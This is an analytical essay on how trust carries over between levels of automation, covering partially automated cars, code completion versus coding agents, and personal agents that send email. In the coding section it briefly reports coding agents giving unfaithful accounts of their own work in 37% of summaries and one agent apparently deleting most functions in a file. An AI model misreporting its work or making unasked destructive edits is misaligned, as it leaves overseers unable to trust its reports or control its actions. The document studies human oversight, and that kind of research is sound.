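A few investigated crashes can't show how often lapses in supervision cause harm. Ford reported 35 crashes involving its Level 2 systems to the American regulator between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal, and the NTSB thinks such reports are incomplete. An IIHS researcher said in 2020 that investigators had found driver disengagement to be a major factor in every fatal crash with partial automation that IIHS knew of. But these crashes are not a representative sample, and they exclude drivers who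 were watching and braked in time.

Some of the harm might have happened without the automation, since people get distracted in ordinary cars too. Reagan and colleagues say it is still unclear whether drivers are safer with partial automation than without it. A distracted driver should be better off in a car that stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the same help may encourage her to look away more often.

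## Cars with several levels of automation, and what they are called

A driver who reads messages on the motorway is misusing a Level 2 system but may be using a Level 3 system as its maker intended. Some cars offer both, so a driver can switch between them several times on one trip. These cars provide the closest thing in driving to a direct test of whether trust carries over between levels of autonomy, because the driver and the car stay the same while the level changes.

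### What changes between Level 2 and Level 3

At Level 3, unlike Level 2, the driver may look away from the road until the car asks her to take over. Wald (2024) notes in *Multimodal Feedback for Passengers of Automated Driving Vehicles* that German law lets a Level 3 driver use a smartphone but not sleep, because she must be able to take over at any time.

Level 3 systems work only in narrow conditions. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) describes a United Nations regulation on Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads where the two directions of traffic are physically separated. The regulation originally capped their speed at 60 km/h. Since 2022 the cap has been 130 km/h for cars that can also change lanes while bringing themselves to a safe state. The car hands control back to the driver in bad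 weather, at roadworks and in tunnels. Some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and these narrow conditions.

A driver with a Level 3 car therefore still does much of her driving at lower levels, and she has to notice each change, which the car may not make easy. In *Engagement in Non-Driving Related Tasks as a Non-Intrusive Measure for Mode Awareness* (2020), Forster and colleagues from BMW and the Technical University of Munich used a simulated car that steered and kept its distance in the same way at Levels 2 and 3, but could change lanes by itself only at Level 3. The display was green at Level 2. At Level 3 it was blue and showed a wider view of the traffic, and the steering wheel also lit up blue. If a driver at Level 3 set a speed above 130 km/h, the car switched to Level 2 and went on steering as before, but she became responsible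 for watching the road again.

### Experiments on switching between levels

Feldhütter, Segler and Bengler presented an experiment in 2017 in which drivers alternated between Levels 2 and 3 in one stage and used only Level 2 in another. According to Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, alternating made drivers less aware of which mode was active and led to more mode errors, which are actions that would suit a different mode from the one that is on. The comparison with Level 2 alone matters because drivers make some of these errors in any Level 2 car. Feldhütter and colleagues also tried a display that adapted to the situation, but found no effect on mode awareness.

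In a second experiment in 2018, Feldhütter and other colleagues tested whether a stretch of manual driving between Level 3 and Level 2 would help drivers notice the change. They judged mode awareness by where drivers looked and how much they did things other than driving, and found differences on both measures. The experiment did not show whether these differences would last as drivers got used to the car.

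The BMW study followed drivers' behaviour over repeated use. Its 49 participants, all BMW employees, drove for about an hour in five blocks, and in each block they switched six times between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. A tablet in the centre console showed a field of circles, and participants could choose to touch the one larger than the rest. The researchers counted the touches in the 20 seconds after each switch and in the 20 seconds before the next.

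Drivers used the tablet considerably more at Level 3 than at Level 2, so as a group they behaved as if they knew the difference. At both levels, their use of it rose over the first three blocks and then levelled off. The rise was much larger at Level 3, where looking away is allowed, than at Level 2, where it isn't.

The rise in tablet use at Level 2 could mean that drivers carried trust down from Level 3, that they came to trust Level 2 through using it, or that they were getting bored. Every driver used both levels, so there was no comparison group that used Level 2 alone. Drivers entered Level 2 sometimes from Level 3 and sometimes from manual driving. A difference between those two cases would have been informative, but the follow-up tests compared only the levels and the blocks. Tablet use was also low, averaging no more than two touches in the 20 seconds after a switch. At Level 2,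 the car asked drivers to hold the wheel after 15 seconds of hands-free driving. The tablet task was also dull and unrewarded, and a phone with new messages might have tempted drivers more.

A driver who uses a tablet at Level 2 may know that she shouldn't. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) gives the example of a driver who texts a spouse while Level 2 is active. The driver may believe that a higher level is active, or may know the mode and decide that the message matters more. A confused driver may also do the right thing, either by luck or because the display prompts them to.

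Transfer of trust adds another possibility to Plum and Shi's example, that the driver knows Level 2 is on but trusts it as much as Level 3. Even if she correctly named the active mode, researchers would have to ask how well she expected Level 2 to cope without her, because a driver who texts despite the risk would give a lower estimate than one who thinks there is hardly any risk.

### Mode errors on a real road

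Kim and colleagues observed 16 regular users of adaptive cruise control driving a Volvo on a highway in Gothenburg. Participants drove by hand or with Level 2. When they switched on what they believed was Level 3, a hidden driver in the back seat took over, a setup researchers call a Wizard-of-Oz study. Before the drive, participants heard an explanation of both automated modes, much as they might at a dealership. They then drove for about 45 minutes, with Level 3 available only on certain stretches.

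| Error | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 |
| Took hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Unsure of the mode after taking over from Level 3 | 3 | 3 |

For the second error, Kim and colleagues give the number of drivers as four in their text and 15 in their table.

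Some of these errors are harmless. Trying to start Level 3 in the wrong place does no harm unless the driver then wrongly believes that it is on. Holding the wheel at Level 3 is unnecessary but safe, and it may be a sign of caution. One driver who did so reported still trying to work out the difference between the two systems.

The accidental deactivations are more worrying. Drivers switched Level 2 off by pressing the brake or holding down the accelerator, and noticed only after some time. Even then they didn't understand why it had happened, and they did it again. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier road study by Wilson and colleagues in which drivers often realized the automation was off when the car didn't slow down as they expected, rather than from the display. The drivers also failed to notice an accidental deactivation even though a sound accompanied the change on the display.

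The last error in the table could be just as dangerous. Two of the three drivers expected the car to return to Level 2 when Level 3 ended, because they had been using Level 2 before, but it switched to manual driving. A driver who expects Level 2 might wait for the car to steer around a bend when the automated steering is off. All three cases came at the first request to take over, which suggests that people learn this rule quickly.

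All of this can happen without drivers trusting Level 2 too much. Drivers can also be confused about their role in a car that has no Level 3 mode. Kim and colleagues cite interviews from 2021 in which people who had used a Level 2 car concluded from its good performance that they were not responsible for the driving.

### Habits that pass from the higher level to the lower

The five drivers who took their hands off the wheel at Level 2 are the most likely case of transfer. Kim and colleagues offer several explanations. The drivers may have misunderstood the briefing or thought Level 3 was on. They may have been testing the steering, as they seemed to be in two of the 11 cases, when their hands hovered beside the wheel. Or Level 3 may have raised their trust in the car as a whole, so they kept the habit of letting go even though they knew the mode had changed.

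Kim and colleagues can't say which explanation is right, but knowing the order of events would help. A driver who let go of the wheel at Level 2 before her first stretch of Level 3 can't have picked up the habit at Level 3. Some drivers may also have missed the instruction to hold the wheel. Seven of the 11 cases occurred with the display that showed the instruction as a small icon, and four with the other, which showed it as a large central picture. With so few cases, this difference could be chance.

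If the habit did come from Level 3, trust moved from the more autonomous mode to the simpler one. The argument's second premise is about trust moving up from a simple aid, so this would support it only indirectly, by showing that trust can move between levels. Moving down can also be dangerous, because letting the car drive unwatched is appropriate at Level 3 but becomes overtrust as soon as the car drops to Level 2. The car may drive exactly as it did a second earlier, so the driver gets no new evidence that would lower her trust.

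The study can't test whether trust carries over from simpler aids to more automated systems, because all 16 participants already used adaptive cruise control and there was no comparison group. One participant called Level 2 "cruise control", and so seems to have put it in the same category as the simpler aid. It is unknown whether this made the driver more trusting or more watchful.

### Evidence of caution at higher levels

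Several experiments have found that people trust a system less when it is more autonomous. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) describes two. Verberne and colleagues (2012) found that people trusted a cruise control system less when it could take over from them than when it gave them instructions. Kircher and colleagues (2013) found that people trusted cruise control less when it could follow the car ahead.

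These results count against the idea that people trust whichever system does the most for them, though people could be wary of a more autonomous system and still carry over some trust from the simpler one.

Petkac and colleagues expected the same pattern in their own simulator data from 25 drivers, but the drivers' reported trust did not differ significantly between the levels. Average ratings were 3.56 at Level 2 and 3.70 at Level 3 on one questionnaire, and 6.88 and 8.53 on another. With so few drivers, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

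Petkac and colleagues also recorded the drivers' hand positions around the time of a collision alert in eight near-miss scenarios, on a scale from 1 (both hands resting away from the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand at the top). Level 2 drivers averaged 3.60 and Level 3 drivers 2.45. They interpret a higher hand position as lower trust, so they think the behaviour revealed a difference that did not appear in the questionnaires.

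A simpler explanation may be that the Level 2 group was just following instructions. The simulator drove the same way for both groups, and the researchers created the two "levels" through instructions alone. They told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road, and the Level 3 group to be ready to take over if asked. Hand position was also a poor guide to what drivers said about trust. The only significant correlation was the opposite of what one would expect, with Level 3 drivers who reported less distrust keeping their hands higher on the wheel.

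The experiment is therefore weak evidence about trust. It is better evidence that a description of the driver's job can change what people do, even when the car behaves the same way.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied how experts use Level 3. Their eight participants were professional driving assessors who train future examiners in the Netherlands. Each sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a hidden driver imitated a Level 3 system in real traffic. The researchers told the assessors they did not need to watch the road while the system was on.

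They mostly supervised the car anyway, as if it were at Level 2, checking their mirrors and looking for hazards. There were a few exceptions, such as one person who glanced at his phone. They also took control 43 times without a request from the car, often because it drove too slowly or left a gap that might annoy other drivers. The car issued more than 80 takeover requests in total, so staying attentive may have been easier than repeatedly switching between watching and not watching.

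So these drivers carried their vigilance over from ordinary driving to Level 3. This shows that Level 3 doesn't automatically make people inattentive, but it is weak evidence about other drivers, as some of the assessors recognised. One put his alertness down to his profession, and another thought that ordinary drivers would check their mirrors less. The assessors also had to describe their thoughts aloud throughout the drive, which gave them a reason to keep looking for things to describe.

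### Knowing what the car has

Experience with driver assistance might also protect people by teaching them what their cars do. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 American owners of recent cars that came with both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard. Yet 17.1% said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane-keeping assistance. Owners who were right and confident tended to mention previous use of the function, clear feedback from the car, or an explanation from a dealer.

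This knowledge is more basic than what the drivers in Gothenburg needed. An owner can know that her car has lane keeping without knowing whether it is on or who is responsible for the steering. DeGuzman and Donmez's survey showed that owning a car with a function does not guarantee an accurate idea of the function's limits.

The questionnaire's design also partly explains the link between confidence and earlier use. Only people who rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 could choose prior use as a reason for it, while the others were shown a list of reasons for doubt. Because every car on the researchers' list had both functions, the survey could identify owners who overlooked a function. It could not identify owners who believed their car had a function it lacked, which is the mistake that could lead a driver to stop steering.

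### What a name suggests

In their experiment, Petkac and colleagues defined the driver's job with words alone. A product's name can also suggest what the job is, and people usually hear the name before they drive the car. The names in use don't make the levels of automation easy to tell apart.

| Name | Maker | Level | May the driver look away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Tesla | 2 | No |
| ProPILOT Assist | Nissan | 2 | No |
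| Pilot Assist | Volvo | 2 | No |
| Super Cruise | General Motors | 2 | No |
| BlueCruise | Ford | 2 | No |
| Drive Pilot | Mercedes-Benz | 3 | Yes, until the car asks her to take over |
| Personal Pilot | BMW | 3 | Yes, until the car asks her to take over |

The word "pilot" appears in names at both levels. Someone who has rightly learned to look away from the road with Drive Pilot could assume that this is also safe with Autopilot. Trust would then carry over downward, as in a car with two modes, but here the driver changes cars and the similar names link the two systems.

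The word "Cruise" in a system's name invites a comparison with cruise control. This may raise trust in a system that also steers if the driver has had years of good experience with cruise control. But it may also remind her that she is still the driver, since drivers don't expect ordinary cruise control to handle a junction. The comparison is accurate in one respect for BlueCruise, which, like cruise control, has difficulty with stationary vehicles.

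A name can therefore help trust carry over by putting two products in one category, the mechanism Lee and See describe. It can also create trust in someone who has used neither product. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control Use* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) uses the term "autonowashing" for marketing that exaggerates what automation can do and so misleads people about its reliability.

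Researchers could separate the two effects by describing the same system under different names and testing each name on both people who have used cruise control and people who haven't. Trust would be carrying over from the simpler aid if "cruise" raised trust only among people who had used cruise control, whereas an equal rise in both groups would mean the name itself was creating trust. Comparing owners of existing products, as the IIHS survey of regular users did, can't separate the effects because the cars, marketing and owners differ along with the names.

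Drawing on earlier research, Mohammad and colleagues conclude that clear names that don't mislead, together with training, can help drivers form more accurate expectations. But a plain name may not be enough. In the Gothenburg study, the briefing called the two modes "supervised driving" and "unsupervised driving", which are about as direct as names can be, yet five of the 16 drivers took their hands off the wheel in the supervised mode. More might have done so with a vaguer name, but Kim and colleagues had no group that was given one. "Supervised" also implies that drivers must watch the road but not what they should do with their hands, and Super Cruise and BlueCruise allow drivers to supervise with their hands off the wheel.

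## From code completion to coding agents: what developers check

A driver supervises mainly by watching the road, but a programmer using a coding agent has to choose what to check. With code completion, she judges only a few lines at a time. When an agent moves her database, it produces a plan, a series of commands, a large change to the code and a summary, and she can catch different mistakes in each.

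| What she can check | When | What she can miss if she checks nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Before the work starts | Places where the agent departs from the plan |
| The commands | During the work, if the agent asks first | Mistakes in the finished code |
| The change to the code | Before she merges it | Deleted records and other effects outside the code |
| The summary | At the end | Anything the agent leaves out or misreports |

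A programmer can closely check one part of a coding agent's work, such as its code or its commands, and still supervise the agent badly. The programmer's choice of what to check also makes supervision hard to measure, because someone who stops reading commands may be reviewing the code instead.

### How programmers checked completions

Early research on GitHub Copilot, which offers code completions, found that programmers put effort into checking its suggestions. Barke and colleagues saw them read the code, run it, consult documentation and use static analysis tools, which search for errors without running the program (Yang and colleagues summarise these methods). Barke and colleagues also distinguished between using completions to do something faster and using them to explore possible solutions (described in *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025). A programmer who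 already knows what she wants to write can often judge a suggestion at a glance, but one who is exploring has less to compare it with.

Chen and colleagues report that Mozannar and colleagues found programmers spent 22.4% of their time verifying code suggestions, or about 13 minutes of every hour.

This checking didn't always work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. So a programmer's good record with completions may include mistakes she never noticed, which makes it even weaker evidence about an agent.

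### Copilot users try an agent

Chen and colleagues compared Copilot with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in an experiment in April and May 2025. They recruited 20 students who used Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. Each student worked on two problems of the same type, one with each tool, for 40 minutes each and in random order. The types were analysing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing project, and fixing a bug in an existing project.

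The students solved 25% of the problems with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Those who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent. The averages are imprecise, since they come from about five successes with Copilot and 12 with the agent.

The two times were also measured differently. For Copilot, the researchers counted the whole session. For the agent, they counted only the time between the agent stopping and starting again, so ten minutes spent closely watching it work added nothing to the total. With the agent's working time included, the average was 27.9 minutes. The students could have left the agent alone for half of that time, but the data don't show whether they did.

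The students also checked code differently with the two tools. They always ran the code themselves when using Copilot, but tended to ask the agent to run it, show them the changes and explain where it had made them. This saves effort but relies on the agent's own account, and Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of such accounts. More than half of the students (55%) said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although the overall preference for Copilot was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Some students did monitor the agent, including one who asked whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file and, if so, why.

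The second premise is about people like these students, who knew a simpler tool well and were using an agent for the first time. They rated the agent as more competent than a human programmer, yet leaned against using it instead of Copilot in future. They don't seem uncritically enthusiastic, but the study didn't test the premise. Chen and colleagues did not measure trust or plant any faults, and they had no comparison group without Copilot experience. In the Copilot sessions, the students got most of their code from the chat window, so the experiment hardly involved code completion. OpenHands was running on a model from early 2025, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents.

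### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how they supervise agents in everyday work. The researchers recruited participants in August and September 2026 through social media, personal referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. The typical respondent had used agents for a year, and half used them daily. The sample isn't representative of developers in general, and the researchers discarded about two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly.

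About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these respondents, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Across the seven kinds of action in the survey, the share of all respondents who often approved without looking closely ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet or outside services.

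Code completion may help explain this gap, because it gives people practice in judging code but none in judging commands. The programmer may carry over careful habits from her completion tool, read all forty edited files, and still approve a command that deletes customer records. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about earlier use of completion tools, so their survey can't confirm this explanation. A quick approval can also be sensible if the command is familiar or harmless.

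Respondents also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Some developers may apply one level of trust to everything an agent does, or may be more willing than others to trust machines. The software may also contribute, since many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session. Developers who gave agents more autonomy checked less for many combinations of activity and action, rather than checking more closely to compensate.

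Developers who distrust an agent do not necessarily check its code carefully. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Agreement was somewhat stronger among those who found it mentally demanding to monitor agents while doing other work (a correlation of 0.24) or to deal with approval requests and other interruptions (0.22). These correlations are weak, with 0.24 accounting for about 6% of the variation, and the other eight supervision activities in the survey showed no clear relationship. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since not understanding the code may make monitoring harder.

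Of the developers who answered a question about what would make them give agents more autonomy, 66% wanted more reliable work. Thirty-five percent wanted to see what the agent was doing and why, 34% wanted limits on what it could access or do, and 19% wanted a way to contain and undo its mistakes. In all, 59% asked for at least one of these three protections. If these developers act on what they said, a good record alone would probably not be enough for many of them. Being able to see and undo an agent's actions would also reduce two quantities in the earlier formula for uncaught harm, the chance of missing an error and the damage a missed error does.

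Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

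The decline looks like complacency, though tiredness or boredom could also explain it. The overall rate may be unusually low because the testers worked in a special environment where their own projects were not at risk. Anthropic also published the result in an announcement promoting an automatic replacement for human approval.

According to the same announcement, people in ordinary use approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them, so the high approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with plans than with single commands. Even so, five of the ten practitioners interviewed for *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) had accepted plans they did not fully understand.

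### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions to examine how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

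Experienced users may have become complacent, approving everything automatically because nothing has gone wrong so far. If so, they would miss a serious mistake. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. A new user who approves each action can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, but someone who has switched off approval requests has to interrupt to stop it.

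The higher interruption rate is weaker evidence of closer monitoring than it seems, because the rate can also rise when turns get longer. Suppose a user interrupts 5% of turns, and her chance of interrupting in any given minute stays the same. If turns become twice as long, she will interrupt nearly 10% of them. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

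In a sample of interruptions that Claude sorted, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct the agent (32%). In another 17% of cases, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who stops an agent because it is slow may not have checked its work.

The rise in automatic approval has other possible explanations too. Claude Code then asked before each action by default, so some users may have wanted automatic approval already but taken a while to find the setting. The comparison also does not follow one fixed group of people as they gain experience. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so a person had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. Such heavy users may have differed from the rest from the start.

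Developers can also reasonably intervene less when an agent improves. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent needed less correction, the staff's trust may have stayed well calibrated.

Researchers could plant faults to test whether experienced users have become complacent or have only changed how they supervise. Complacent users would miss more of the faults as they gained experience, while users who had only changed their method would catch at least as many as before. Anthropic's paid testers missed more dangerous commands as their sessions went on, but that does not show how months of experience would affect users.

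In either case, the trust came from using the same agent, so this is trust growth, not transfer from a simpler aid. Later records will be harder to interpret because in August 2026 Anthropic made automated review of actions the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. A user who no longer approves actions by hand may just have kept the default setting.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

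Many software teams have a second person check a change before it becomes part of the project. The author submits the change as a pull request, and a reviewer can comment on it, approve it or ask for corrections. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The study covered 11,429 reviews from seven months in 2025.

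The reviewers approved agents' pull requests 30.1% of the time in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. On average, they also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of pull requests written by humans in the same projects fell over the period, although *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up study, reports no clear trend. In either case, the reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient in general.

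Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause, meaning that reviewers got used to approving agents' code and inspected it less. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust an agent would approve more often but inspect its code just as thoroughly. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because if the agents' code improved, a reviewer could read every line and still find less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers didn't measure code quality, so they can't rule this out.

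They also looked at reviewers who had dealt with more than one agent. Approval rose by similar amounts for three agents: 9.8 percentage points for Copilot's agent, 9.4 for OpenAI's Codex and 8.7 for Cognition's Devin. This could be because good experience with one agent raised trust in the others, or because all three improved. Very few reviewers had enough reviews of two agents for a direct comparison. Even clear evidence that trust carries over between agents would not show that it carries over from a completion tool to an agent.

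*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. Pull requests with traces of AI use were typically less likely than others to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a small number of people who submit many AI-written changes may account for most of it.

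### Twice the output and no more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's records to examine what can happen when agents produce code faster than people can read it. It follows 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year.

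| | Before the order to double output | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed a smaller share of the changes and commented on fewer, but the share of pull requests that undid earlier work (reverts) declined slightly. This seems to count against the fourth premise, because if human review had been catching many serious mistakes, we might expect more reverts when people reviewed less.

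But reverts are an incomplete measure of harm. Developers often repair a faulty change with a new one instead of undoing it. Some faults take months to appear, and code that works but is hard to maintain may never be reverted. The revert rate also depends on how many faults developers notice. Suppose 4% of changes are bad and developers notice and revert half of them, for a revert rate of 2%. If 8% of changes are bad but developers notice and revert only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%, but the bad changes left in the product rise from 2% to 6% of all changes.

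The increase in bug fixes at the company could be a sign of such hidden faults. He and colleagues estimate that developers' use of AI multiplied their bug-fix pull requests by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests of all kinds. The extra fixes may have repaired new AI-written code, or developers, now working faster, may have cleared a backlog of old bugs. But in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes went in, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they do not rule out slower damage. Automated reviewers may also have caught mistakes that people would otherwise have found.

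The company's records are weak support for the third premise, because workload explains the less thorough review at least as well as trust does. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. The company also began to let automated systems approve some changes.

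Reviewers checked AI-written code at least as closely as other code. After the order to double output, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same author in the same month, and they were no less likely to get a human review. If reviewers had come to trust AI-written code more than other code, we would expect it to get fewer comments and fewer human reviews.

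### Low trust and heavy use

Developers use AI heavily even though many say they distrust it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received responses from more than 49,000 people in its 2025 survey. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that use of AI tools was rising while trust in their output was falling. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, 33% trusted it, and only 3% trusted it highly. The most common complaint, from 66%, was about answers that are almost right.

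Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and He and colleagues cite it as finding that over 70% of developers use AI daily. Wu and colleagues report that the use of agents rose from 31% of developers in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Trust may also have changed since 2025. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), an article by the training company Ardan Labs, describes areas where confidence is growing. Our World in Data cautions that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see these surveys, so respondents may not be typical of all developers.

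Programmers can use a tool heavily without trusting it much if its output is quick to check. Suppose a code completion is right one time in three, takes 5 seconds to read, and saves 30 seconds when it is right. The programmer gains 5 seconds per suggestion on average, even though she expects most of them to be wrong. Now suppose an agent also succeeds one time in three, saves three hours when it does, and takes an hour to check. On average, checking takes as much time as the agent saves. She has to stop using the agent, find a faster way to check, or check less than she thinks she should. Low trust therefore doesn't ensure close supervision, particularly if her employer has told her to double her output.

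The survey figures don't measure how trust in one tool carries over to another. The 2025 trust question covered AI tools as a whole, so a developer who trusted completions but distrusted agents had to give a single answer for both.

### An experiment that follows people from completion to agents

None of these studies follows the same people from code completion to agents to see whether the first experience changes how they supervise agents, and no other study that does so has been found. Chen and colleagues gave experienced Copilot users their first agent but had no comparison group. The developers in He and colleagues' study moved from Cursor, an AI code editor, to Claude Code. But the move happened across the company at about the same time as the order to double output and the release of several new models, so the researchers did not try to separate the effects of the two tools.

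A direct test would assign the earlier experience at random.

1. Researchers would recruit programmers who had never used a coding agent and divide them randomly into two groups. For a month, one group would work with a good completion tool and the other would do the same kind of work without one.
2. Both groups would then read the same description of an agent. Before using it, they would estimate the chance that it could write a correct function, move a database without losing records, and report accurately on its own work.
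3. Everyone would use the agent on the same jobs, in an isolated copy of a project. The researchers would plant a faulty line of code, a dangerous command and a false statement in a summary. They would record what people opened, how long they spent on it and which faults they caught.
4. A third group, also without the month of completions, would have extra time and instructions to check everything. Its results would show which faults an attentive person can catch.

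The second premise predicts that the completion group, before using the agent, would expect more of it. Good completions might justify higher expectations for the function, but hardly for the other two tasks. The third premise predicts that the group would also check the agent's work less and miss more faults. If the group missed more faults without having expected more of the agent, the cause might be a habit of accepting suggestions quickly. If it caught more faults in the code, its month of judging completions would have been useful training.

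The first session would matter most, before experience of the agent itself replaces carried-over trust. The planted faults would also need to be moderately easy to find. If only 13.6% of people catch a dangerous command, as in Anthropic's test, carried-over trust could not lower the figure much. If half of one group catches a fault, the researchers would need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% in another group. Three groups would require about 1,170 people, not many more than the 1,053 testers Anthropic hired, but each would have to take part for a month.

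## Personal agents that handle email, files and accounts

Outside programming, the simple aid is usually a chatbot. When someone asks a chatbot for an email, she gets a draft that nobody else sees until she pastes it into her mail program and sends it, so she has a chance to read it first. A personal agent can both write and send the email, so if she types her usual request, she may lose that chance. The second premise would hold here if months of good answers from chatbots led people to trust an agent to act unchecked.

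### What the agents can do

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents inside ChatGPT. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Before that, they came with a $100 plan. Dots can also start work without a request. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (OpenAI) gives an example in which a Dot finds that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords.

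OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. It can run commands, read and write files, and send messages by email, WhatsApp and Telegram. The first line of its website begins, "Clears your inbox, sends emails, manages your calendar" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

### Five tasks with one agent

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw for the first time. The students knew chatbots well. All had used ChatGPT, and most had also used GitHub Copilot or Claude. Twelve had tried some tool that acts for its user, mostly only a few times.

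In a 45-minute session, each student used OpenClaw for five tasks, always in the same order. The agent looked for a tuition deadline in a folder of documents, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared three internship offers, planned a two-day schedule, and worked out which file was the final version of an assignment. The documents were invented and the email went to a test account. After each task, students rated several things from 1 to 5, including how successful the agent had been, how much they trusted it, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

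| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wants agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find deadline | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Send email | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check submission | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

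The students' trust looks more component-specific than system-wide. They trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with three of the other four tasks, and their wish for approval was much stronger for the email than for any other task. If they had trusted the whole agent as they trusted a chatbot, their ratings should have been similar throughout. The agent had found the deadline just before the email task, and students rated its success at that 4.80, but this did not keep trust high for the email. The email did not visibly damage trust in the next task either, since that task, the internship comparison, got the highest trust of all.

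Pochampally and colleagues think the email stood out because it was irreversible and another person would see it. High stakes alone don't explain the result, since the submission check had the highest stakes and students hardly wanted to approve anything there. The researchers had classed that task as irreversible too, but the agent only named a file, and the student still had to hand it in. Students may simply have cared about who took the last step. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways.

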